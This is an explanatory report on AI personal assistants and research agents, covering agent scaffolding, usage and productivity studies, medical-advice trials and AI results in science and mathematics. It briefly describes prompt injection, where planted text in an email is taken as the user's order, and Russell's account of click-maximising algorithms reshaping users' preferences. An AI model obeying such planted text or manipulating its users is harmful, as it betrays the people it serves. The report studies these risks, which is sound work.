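# AI personal assistants and automated scientific research: near-term benefits and hazards

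## What are AI personal assistants and automated research systems?

An AI personal assistant is software that handles everyday tasks for one person, such as reading email, keeping a calendar, booking travel, shopping and calling businesses. An automated research system does research tasks for a scientist, such as searching the literature, writing and running code, proposing experiments and, in some cases, operating laboratory equipment. Both rely on a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text, code or instructions in response to input.

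Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa have existed for more than a decade, but they mostly responded to predefined commands. Newer assistants take a goal stated in ordinary words and work out the steps. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, which can send emails, book travel and make payments, as Revell reported in *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails* (2026). By the week Muse reached Britain, people in the United States and Canada had downloaded it 11 million times, according to The Week's *Muse*. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* announced similar functions for the Gemini assistant, free for hundreds of millions of people in six countries.

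### A language model in a loop

On its own, a language model takes in text and puts out text, though most current models also handle images and sound. To let the model do anything else, a developer writes a program around it. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, which are programs or services the model can call, such as a mailbox, a web browser, a code runner or a laboratory robot. Each tool comes with a short description of what it does and how to call it. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or spending.

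A language model that runs in such a loop is an agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". To open a mailbox, the model writes a request and the scaffolding carries it out, so a developer can add a spending cap or a step that waits for the user's approval to the scaffolding.

A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. The request, the tool descriptions, every email opened and every result so far must fit inside this window, and anything outside it does not affect the next step. Long tasks overflow the window, so developers give agents memory, which is storage outside the window from which the scaffolding copies relevant pieces back in. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses "memory" more broadly,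 to cover four kinds: the active conversation, a searchable store that lasts for one session, a store that persists between sessions, and learned patterns of tool use.

The user's instructions and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, so an agent can mistake planted text for an order from its user (an attack called prompt injection). Errors also carry forward, because each step starts from the results of the one before. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, errors are independent and nobody catches them, a fifty-step task will come out right only about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). This figure is only an illustration, since real agents do sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes.

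Surveys describe general and scientific agents as having much the same parts. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) with reasoning, planning, memory and tool use. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists five core abilities of a scientific agent: planning, tool use, memory, collaboration between agents and improvement over time. A personal assistant differs from a research agent mostly in its tools, the data behind them and the person it works for.

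### An assistant's task: moving a flight

Suppose a user writes, "Move my Thursday flight to Friday and tell everyone affected." The steps below are made up, but they use functions that Google and Meta describe for their products.

| Step | What the assistant can read | What it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the booking | The mailbox, including all the mail that has nothing to do with the trip | Nothing yet |
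| Work out whom the move affects | Calendar, invitations, address book | Nothing yet |
| Look for Friday flights | The airline's site and any other page it opens | Nothing, unless it reserves a seat |
| Change the ticket | The airline account, through a stored password, and the payment card | The booking and the user's bank balance |
| Update the calendar | The calendar | The user's entries, and meetings that other people share |
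| Tell people | Earlier messages and contact details | What colleagues, clients and the hotel now believe |

Assistants do most of their reading before they take any visible action, and they read much more than the task involves. The Week notes that Muse requests access to the user's email account and calendar and, to work at full capacity, the address book, bank account and credit card. Google says Gemini can log in to a customer's utility portal through Google's password manager.

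The assistant makes its changes late in the task, and some are harder to undo than others. The user can correct a calendar entry in seconds, but an airline may keep the fare difference, and an email to a client stays in the client's inbox. The assistant could also misinterpret "everyone". If it includes the client, whom the user wanted to phone personally, that mistake at the second step leads it to send the client a message at the last step.

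Companies try to catch such errors just before the assistant acts. Shivam reports in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark* that Spark, Google's background agent, needs the user's approval for certain sensitive actions. Muse runs on a dedicated machine in Meta's cloud, and a separate system, Sentinel, controls its internet access and sensitive actions. Gemini users can set a spending cap in advance. These are the companies' own descriptions, and how well the designs work has to be tested.

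### A research task: from a question to a paper

A scientist wants to know, for example, which of several hundred additives makes a battery last longer. She gives a research agent that question, a budget and access to the laboratory's computers.

The agent begins by searching the literature, where it can read journals, databases and anything else the web search returns. At this stage it changes only its own notes, but all its later work depends on them. Next it writes code, perhaps a simulation that ranks the additives. To do this it can read the laboratory's datasets and existing programs, create or overwrite files, install software and use computing time. For the experiment, it may send instructions to a robot that mixes and tests small cells. It reads the instruments, and its actions now have physical effects, since they use up chemicals, occupy equipment and can damage both. If the laboratory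 has no robot, the agent writes a protocol for a person to carry out.

During analysis, the agent reads the measurements and decides how to treat them, including which failed cells to leave out. These decisions can change the conclusion a great deal without changing the raw data. Finally, the agent writes up the work and can draw on all of its notes and results to do so. If someone publishes the write-up, it changes the scientific record.

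Wei and colleagues divide the same process into four stages: observation and hypothesis; planning and execution of experiments; analysis; and synthesis and validation. They stress that agents can combine and revisit these stages in any order. For example, the battery agent may return to the literature after a disappointing result.

The two tasks differ in how the person discovers a mistake. A traveller whose ticket still reads Thursday will notice at the airport at the latest. A wrong ranking of additives looks just like a right one, so the scientist may need to repeat the experiment to tell whether it is correct.

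### Degrees of autonomy in research

Research systems differ in how much of this course they run. At the lowest level of the scale that Wei and colleagues propose, AI is a tool for one step, such as predicting the properties of a molecule. The scientist picks a set of N examples, each with an input x and a known answer y, and training selects the model M with the smallest average error:

(1/N) · Σ L(M(xᵢ), yᵢ)

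where L measures how far each prediction is from the known answer. The model then turns a new input into a prediction, and there its part ends.

At the second level, the system is an automated research assistant. A scientist supplies a hypothesis, a goal G and a set of tools, and the agent carries out one stage of the work, such as a standard data analysis or a series of experiments. Wei and colleagues write this as a finite sequence of actions, a₀ to a_T. The agent's policy π (its rule for choosing actions) selects them given G and the tools. After the last action, control returns to the scientist.

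The third level is what they call an autonomous scientific partner, which forms hypotheses, tests them and revises them with little human help. Its policy maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ · I(Hₜ ; sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here Hₜ is the set of hypotheses at step t, sₜ is the agent's knowledge and evidence so far, and I is the information that the next state gives about those hypotheses after the agent takes action aₜ. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later discoveries less weight. The sum has no last step, and the agent may alter Hₜ as it goes, so the agent now chooses what to investigate within the broad directions the scientist sets. The scientist also judges the results. The formula states an ideal that existing systems do not actually compute. Wei and colleagues treat a fourth level, for systems that would invent new instruments or whole theoretical frameworks, as a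 future prospect.

The third level covers a wide range of systems, including Robin, which proposed a new therapeutic use for an existing drug, and Coscientist, which planned and executed a chemical reaction. Proposing a hypothesis for people to test is much less than running the whole study. Some second-level agents, meanwhile, already automate chemical experiments. The scale therefore measures who chooses the question, with little regard to what tools and materials the system can control. That control often matters more for judging hazards. An agent that picks its own hypotheses but can only fetch papers ranks above one that follows a fixed protocol on a synthesis robot, even though the second agent handles real chemicals and the first can do very little damage.

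### Where the concern came from

Concern about AI of this limited kind predates the current products. Much of *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2015 review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was about people losing control of a very advanced AI. The review observed that this would seem to require an AI of extremely broad scope. A narrower one might only analyse scientific papers and propose further experiments, without any skill in strategy, social influence or cybersecurity, and might still change the world significantly before fully general AI existed. The review also considered deliberate misuse, including surveillance and cyberattacks, and judged it potentially as important as loss of control, and less studied.

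Today's research agents mostly run on general-purpose language models, rather than the specialised paper-reading system the review described. A model that can summarise a chemistry paper can also write a persuasive letter or look for flaws in software.

Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, was likewise concerned mainly with superhuman AI, but he counted personal assistants and much faster science among the near-term benefits, and described misuses ranging from autonomous weapons to viral sabotage. His most relevant example for assistants is social media. Russell argues that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks can succeed by changing its users' preferences so that they are easier to predict. He blames such algorithms for grave political damage, though how much they caused is disputed. An algorithm needs only a badly chosen objective and influence over many people to have this effect,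 not great intelligence. An assistant that reads its user's mail and chooses what they buy would have more information about the user, and more influence over them, than a news feed has.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent with a natural-language interface that plans and executes sequences of actions for a user, in one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. The last condition is demanding because it judges success by what the user expects rather than by the literal wording of a request. The risks listed include accidents from misread instructions, malicious use, manipulation, misplaced trust, emotional dependence and loss of privacy. The list also covers effects on society, such as unequal access, misinformation, economic disruption and environmental damage.

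Some of these risks appear only when many people use assistants at once. *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (Gabriel and Manzini, 2024), a summary of the work, gives the example of thousands of assistants crashing a service by trying to book it at the same moment. Most of the contributors worked at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, so the list came largely from inside a company that now sells such a product. The work anticipated risks to look for before there was much of a record to examine.

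### Near-term harms and extreme scenarios

In this report, an extreme scenario is human extinction, an AI takeover or a permanent seizure of power. A near-term harm falls short of all three and does not require an AI that outperforms people in every area. Examples are a leaked mailbox and a false result that misdirects a laboratory's research for a year. Severity alone does not determine the category. If an agent helped someone cause a disease outbreak, many people could die, but it would still be a near-term harm because a person used a limited system and the surviving institutions could respond.

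Open Philanthropy said that losing control would require an AI that has broad scope and also works as an agent, choosing actions by their likely consequences. Assistants that plan and act are now consumer products, so the second requirement separates the two categories less well than it did in 2015. The categories still differ in whether people keep the ability to notice the harm, stop the system and repair at least part of the damage.

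### What different kinds of evidence can show

Evidence about the benefits and harms comes mainly from randomised trials, usage records, benchmarks and incident reports. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by chance to work with or without the AI, so a difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is the effect of the AI. The result holds for the people, tasks and model version in the trial, and the model may be out of date by publication. Usage records log what people asked for and what the system did. They cover real use on a scale that trials rarely reach, but they usually lack a comparison group, so they cannot show what the same people would have managed alone. The company that holds the records also often decides what to release. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It allows a clean comparison between models but usually leaves out the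 user. Gabriel and colleagues warn of an "evaluation gap", in which tests of the model alone can miss the ways an assistant falls short among people, institutions and other assistants. An incident report establishes that a particular harm occurred and, if the investigation was good, how. One sound report is enough to refute the claim that something cannot happen, but it gives no rate, because nobody has counted the uneventful uses. Company announcements often contain weaker evidence than any of these, such as Google's anecdote about its own product, Gemini, tracing one household's surprise $389 electricity bill to a heat pump running at peak prices.

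## What do personal assistants do well for the people who use them?

So far, people have mostly used assistants to answer questions and help with writing, and most of the evidence about benefits comes from these uses. Much less comes from assistants that take actions in a user's accounts, which are newer.

### What people use assistants for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studies messages that people sent to OpenAI's chatbot from May 2024 to mid-2025, by which time it had about 700 million weekly users. A language model classified one message from each of about 1.1 million sampled conversations, so nobody read the text. Six of the seven authors were affiliated with OpenAI. The sample leaves out business accounts, minors and people who opted out of sharing their messages for training.

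The share of messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later, while total daily messages grew from 451 million to about 2.6 billion. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing. About one message in ten asked for tutoring or teaching, and only 4.2% were about programming.

Personal use of Claude, the chatbot made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, has also grown, from 35% to 42% of conversations by February 2026, according to The Decoder. Anthropic (2026) reported in the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular analysis of Claude usage, that the personal share was around 35% on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. At weekends, people used Claude less for business letters and slide decks and more for emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on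 average, and requests for sleep advice peaked around 5 a.m.

Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. About 49% were "asking", where the user wanted information or advice, 40% were "doing" and 11% were "expressing". "Doing" means that the user wanted ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or a piece of code. The user then decided whether to send or run it. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user had supplied.

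By June 2026, more of the work at Anthropic was agentic. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in a Claude chat window or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. In Claude Code, its programming agent, the median session that produced one contained a single human prompt. People evidently hand over more of a job when the product makes that easy. These usage records don't measure the quality of the posts.

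### Time saved on email

The best measurement of time saved at work comes from a randomised trial of Copilot that Microsoft ran between September 2023 and October 2024. Copilot is an assistant inside Outlook, Word and Teams that summarises, searches and drafts. The trial, reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. Half of them received a Copilot licence, and the software recorded how everyone spent their time.

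Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. During it, workers with a Copilot licence spent 1.3 hours a week less than those without one. That average includes the roughly 10% of licence holders who never used Copilot. People who used it in at least half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31%.

The larger figure comes from the smaller one:

saving for regular users = saving per licence ÷ increase in the share of regular users

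The two published estimates, savings of 1.29 and 3.6 hours, imply that the licence raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points (1.29 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 3.6). This calculation assumes the whole saving came from people who became regular users because of the licence. If occasional users also saved time, 3.6 hours is too high. The 1.29-hour figure doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is safer to quote for what an employer gets by handing out licences.

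Workers with Copilot answered about as many email threads as before, no more slowly, and did less email outside working hours. Regular users gained almost four hours a week of email-free time in blocks of at least 30 minutes. Time in meetings did not change, even though workers used Copilot most often in Teams, the meeting software. The total number of documents they completed did not change significantly either. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox without asking anyone, whereas shorter meetings need everyone's agreement. The median participant had only one close colleague with a licence.

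These results call for caution because three of the four authors worked at Microsoft, whose marketing team recruited the firms, and the firms were keen to try the product. The researchers could not see the content of any work, so they could not judge whether the replies got better or worse. The size of the effect also depends on which tasks are counted. In a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues put the saving at half an hour a week, but that figure covers only reading email.

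### From saved time to pay and output

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used Danish data to check whether time savings of this kind lead to higher pay. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots seem especially useful, including accounting, teaching and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, and compared how pay had changed for chatbot users and for similar non-users.

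They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who reported large productivity gains. The chatbots were not assigned at random, so the comparison assumes that earnings and hours would otherwise have changed similarly for users and non-users. The two groups had similar trends before ChatGPT appeared, which makes the assumption more plausible.

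In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and offered training, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. The average across users was much lower, at 3% of working time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week, according to an earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025). Both figures are the workers' own estimates.

A saving of 3% can easily be real and still leave no trace in pay. Suppose all the saved time turns into extra output and a third of that reaches the worker's wage:

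3% × 1/3 = 1%

The Danish comparison cannot rule out a 1% rise in wages, so it provides little evidence about whether the time savings happened. It does provide evidence that chatbots had not greatly raised their users' wages by the end of 2024.

Time saved by chatbots can fail to raise pay or sales for several reasons. About 85% of Danish users said they put saved time into other job tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Those other tasks may be useful without adding to anything the firm sells or measures. Chatbots also create work. Among users whose employers had not promoted chatbots, 12% reported new workloads because of them. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new AI-related work, largely monitoring and responding to their students' use.

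Chatbot users who changed occupation did see their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, and chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have made such a change. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may help people enter a new occupation by supplying expertise they lack. But people who move to better jobs often see their pay rise anyway, so we can't credit chatbots with the whole difference. There were also too few of these workers to affect the average.

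Even a large benefit outside work would barely register in economic statistics, because no sale takes place when someone gets, for example, a free explanation of a tenancy agreement. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion to American consumers in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. The estimate comes from experiments in which people's choices reveal how much they would pay for a service, so it measures how much people value the tools, which is not quite the same as how much the tools benefit them.

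### Assistants that act

Copilot drafted emails, but the worker still sent them. An assistant that rebooks a flight could save more time, because it takes over the whole errand. It could also cost more when it gets something wrong. The average time saved per errand is roughly

S − C − pR

where S is the time the errand would have taken, C is the time spent giving instructions and checking the result, p is the probability of a mistake that slips through, and R is the time needed to repair it. Suppose a booking would take 20 minutes, checking takes 3 and a bad mistake takes three hours to sort out. With mistakes in 5% of bookings, the user saves 8 minutes on average. Above about 9%, the user would do better to book the flight alone. The numbers are made up, but they explain why an assistant that succeeds nine times out of ten could still waste its user's time. The formula also leaves out money,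 including whether the assistant gets a better price.

Neither the Copilot trial nor the Danish study measured any of these quantities for completed errands. Researchers have had little time to collect such evidence on the newest consumer products. Even a six-month trial of Muse that began on its launch day would not end until March 2027.

In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those who delegated the most work were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. But about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Anthropic also excluded infrequent users, so the survey would mostly miss people who had tried delegating, disliked it and stopped.

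Average time savings are also a poor guide to how much an assistant that acts on a user's behalf could help disabled people. A blind person may be unable to complete a booking on a badly designed website. The relevant measure for them is how many errands the assistant lets them do without another person's help, which a study of office workers' inboxes does not measure.

### Medical advice

People often hope that assistants will give everyone an expert adviser. Chatterji and colleagues argue that ChatGPT probably improves people's work mainly by helping them make decisions. They infer this from what users ask and how satisfied users seem with the answers, but they did not measure the decisions themselves. Medicine is a good test case because many people already ask for medical advice and doctors can often say which answers are right. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) studied people who had at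 least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and donated their chat histories, and 45% of them said they used it for medical advice.

In a randomised trial of 1,298 people in Britain, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether this kind of help works. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, for example see a GP or call an ambulance. Some could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

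According to Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026), a press release on the trial, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group, which didn't use the models, did better, at 47%, as heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* reports.

The chat logs help locate the loss:

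| Who had to identify a relevant condition | How often they did |
| --- | --- |
| The model, given the doctors' scenario | 94.9% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 65–73% |
| The participant, after the conversation | Under 34.5% |
| The control group, with no assigned model | 47% |

Giving the model a participant's description instead of the doctors' text accounted for 22 to 30 percentage points of the drop. Participants often did not know which details mattered. For example, if someone mentions the headache and the drinking but forgets to say that the pain came on suddenly, the description roughly fits a hangover. Small changes in wording also changed the answers a lot, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

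At least another 30 points were lost after the model had named a relevant condition. The model often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants struggled to tell them apart. This is also a problem for satisfaction ratings, because a person who can't recognise a bad answer may rate it highly.

Choosing what to do was harder even for the models alone, which were right in 56.3% of cases. Participants were right in around 43%, with or without a model. Even if they had followed a model's best advice perfectly, they would have chosen wrongly more than four times in ten. This result has little to do with communication, and it is arguably the more important one for a person wondering whether to call an ambulance.

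Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, told heise that the score for the models "alone" is somewhat misleading, because people with expertise had probably written the queries. She is right that the 94.9% includes some human skill, because a doctor had already picked out the relevant facts. The participants had to pick out those facts themselves, which helps explain why they did so much worse. They also worked from invented cases, and people may describe their own symptoms better or worse than someone else's. The three models are now old, so the trial doesn't show how often newer ones would fail.

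### Getting the assistant to ask

A doctor asks about important details the patient has not mentioned. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the models in the Oxford trial had enough knowledge to ask the right questions, but asking was not their objective.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested a form of this idea by randomly assigning 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of an assistant. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Some of these followed the standard questions doctors learn, and others chose their own.

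The versions that interviewed users were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one. With the standard questions, the assistant's list of five diagnoses included the right one in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% when it chose its own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. So a good part of the first loss in the Oxford trial looks fixable by giving the model instructions rather than new medical knowledge.

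The assistant's lists were also more accurate than lists that doctors made from the same transcripts. When only one of the two lists was right, it was the assistant's about two and a half times as often as the doctors'. But the doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone, so the result does not show that the assistant would beat a normal consultation. The researchers, all from Google, checked the lists against participants' self-reported diagnoses. They did not test whether participants understood the list or went on to make a better decision, which is where the Oxford participants had the most trouble.

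### People who have no other adviser

An assistant could most help people who cannot see a doctor or afford a lawyer. Their alternative is often a search engine or a guess, so even a mediocre adviser might help. The Oxford result is discouraging here because the control group also had no professional adviser, yet did at least as well as the people using a model.

The Google study's accuracy figures don't cover people who never reach a doctor. The researchers needed a diagnosis from a health professional to tell whether the assistant was right, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported one. People who never reach a doctor might have different illnesses, or describe them differently, so the figures may not apply to them.

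ChatGPT use has been growing faster in low- and middle-income countries than elsewhere, so more of its users are likely to live where doctors are scarce. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its title with the OpenAI paper, notes that researchers know least about use where it is growing fastest. The Oxford team recruited participants in Britain, and Google checked its results on a panel of Americans. A farmer who describes a fever in Hausa would face both problems the Oxford participants had, and the model was probably trained on far less text in Hausa than in English.

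## How much has AI sped up scientific research?

AI has greatly sped up some steps of research, including literature searches, data analysis and, in 2026, the search for mathematical proofs. Its effect on the speed of whole projects is much less clear. Most of the evidence consists of individual results that companies have announced about their own systems, so for each one it matters who checked it and how long the work would have taken without AI.

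### Proposing hypotheses

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents, all running on Google's Gemini model, that propose hypotheses for scientists to test. A scientist types in a research goal. One agent reads papers and drafts hypotheses, and another criticises them as a journal's referee would. A third runs a tournament that compares hypotheses in pairs through simulated debates and raises the winner's rating, as in chess. Other agents rewrite the leading hypotheses and feed recurring criticisms into the next round. Across 203 research goals, the ratings kept rising as the system used more computing time.

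The system produced those ratings itself, so the researchers also asked biomedical experts to compare its output with that of three ordinary models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would have given each system an average of about 2.5, so the lead was small, and it was based on only 11 goals.

The best-known test of Co-Scientist concerned antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had worked out how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry resistance genes, spread between very different species of bacteria. These pieces, called cf-PICIs, build their own protein shell but take their tails from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Using tails from many kinds of phage lets them enter many kinds of bacteria. Before publishing this finding, the group asked Co-Scientist to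 explain how the same cf-PICIs could exist in so many species. Two days later, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched what the group had found.

The group's experiments were a good check on that answer, although Penadés also co-wrote Google's paper. But New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the system had been working with a 2023 paper by the same group, which already described how these elements steal phage tails. At that time the group thought the elements took tails only from phages in the same cell. Co-Scientist still had to extend the idea to a wider range of phages, but that is a smaller step than people usually describe.

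Comparing the system's two days with the group's years of work would also be wrong, because the group had to find the puzzle and then do the experiments that showed which explanation was right. If Penadés had used Co-Scientist at the start, he would have had a good hypothesis sooner, but he would still have needed the experiments to know it was good.

Gottweis and colleagues also used the system to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its top thirty suggestions, and three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. One of those three, binimetinib, had already shown limited success in a clinical trial on patients with advanced disease. The researchers then used the system to look for drugs with no earlier evidence for this use. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear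 effect.

KIRA6 halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while a control line of non-leukaemia cells needed 180. That gap might allow a dose that harms the cancer and spares healthy tissue. But two of the other three leukaemia cell lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, far more than the control cells. The researchers describe these experiments as an early check that can't replace animal studies or clinical trials. They also didn't compare the system's choices with drugs that oncologists had picked without it, so it is hard to say whether one success in three is a good rate.

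In a third project, the system suggested targets for treating liver fibrosis. Experts selected three, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small lumps of lab-grown human liver tissue. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States to treat cancer.

A dispute in September 2026 raised the Penadés question again. Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, any estimate of how long the discovery took should include those four years.

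### Six months of work in one run

Kosmos, made by Edison Scientific, does more of the research process than Co-Scientist. It takes a dataset and a broad question, then alternates between analysing the data and reading the literature. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe runs of up to 12 hours in which it reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code on average. Scientists who worked with the system estimated that one full run did about six months of their own work.

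That estimate comes from a small group of collaborators, and nobody timed the same project without Kosmos. People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. The tools in that trial are now old, so AI may no longer slow programmers down, but people have probably not become better at judging their own speed.

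Independent scientists checked a sample of statements from Kosmos's reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. Statements about its data analysis or the literature were accurate more often than those that combined several findings into an interpretation, only 58% of which were accurate. Someone has to find the inaccurate statements before relying on a report, and the six-month figure leaves out the time this takes. Four of the seven discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues highlight were new. The other three reproduced findings that human researchers had already made but that Kosmos had not read during its run.

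### Mathematics

AI has had its most striking results in mathematics, where a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can sometimes check it.

The first big claim was a mistake. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there only meant he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. This was still useful, since a mathematician can lose months on a problem that someone else has already solved.

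By May 2026, an OpenAI model had produced a new result on a problem posed by Erdős, who asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points lie in a plane. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. According to OpenAI, outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and on 6 October it published 722 manuscripts.

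The 722 manuscripts cover 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, which the paper very roughly prices at between $100 and $1,000.

OpenAI published results on roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so problems it had given the model. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the model used about 32 hours of computing per published result (3 hours × 4,000/372). That is still very little time compared with the year a mathematician could easily spend on such a problem.

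About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel checks each proof using fixed logical rules, so it won't accept a plausible but invalid argument, as a language model might. But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person must still check that this statement is the one mathematicians were asking about, and nobody had yet done so for these results when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October.

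Human readers have to check the other proofs. Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated one argument and a construction in two papers that relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company revised 14 more. A company representative said about half of the results had gone out without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings.

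Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that he wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. He is sceptical of OpenAI's claim that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, he advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can replicate them, which they can't do while the model is unreleased. Checking that the proofs are correct would not show how quickly the model found them.

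Some of the results have already helped people. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had removed several technical difficulties from his work, though he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays his comments to the Financial Times, reported in late November that the proof had not yet been verified. Other papers are no help in their present form. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

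### The most famous problems

OpenAI's biggest claim before the October release was a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, Mint reports.

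Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the 88 hours exclude a good deal of human work.

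On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. Such a proof would solve part of another Millennium problem. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the claim is misleading. The official description of the problem excludes a weak kind of existence proof unless other techniques establish further properties of the theory, and Woit says the model produced only a weak proof. Five physicists reviewed OpenAI's material before releasing it. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026), Woit says their assessments mainly check whether the Lean code matches the claims in ordinary language, and that those covering the model's related work on other theories are far from complete. Even if Lean verifies the whole proof, that would therefore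 not settle whether it solves part of the prize problem.

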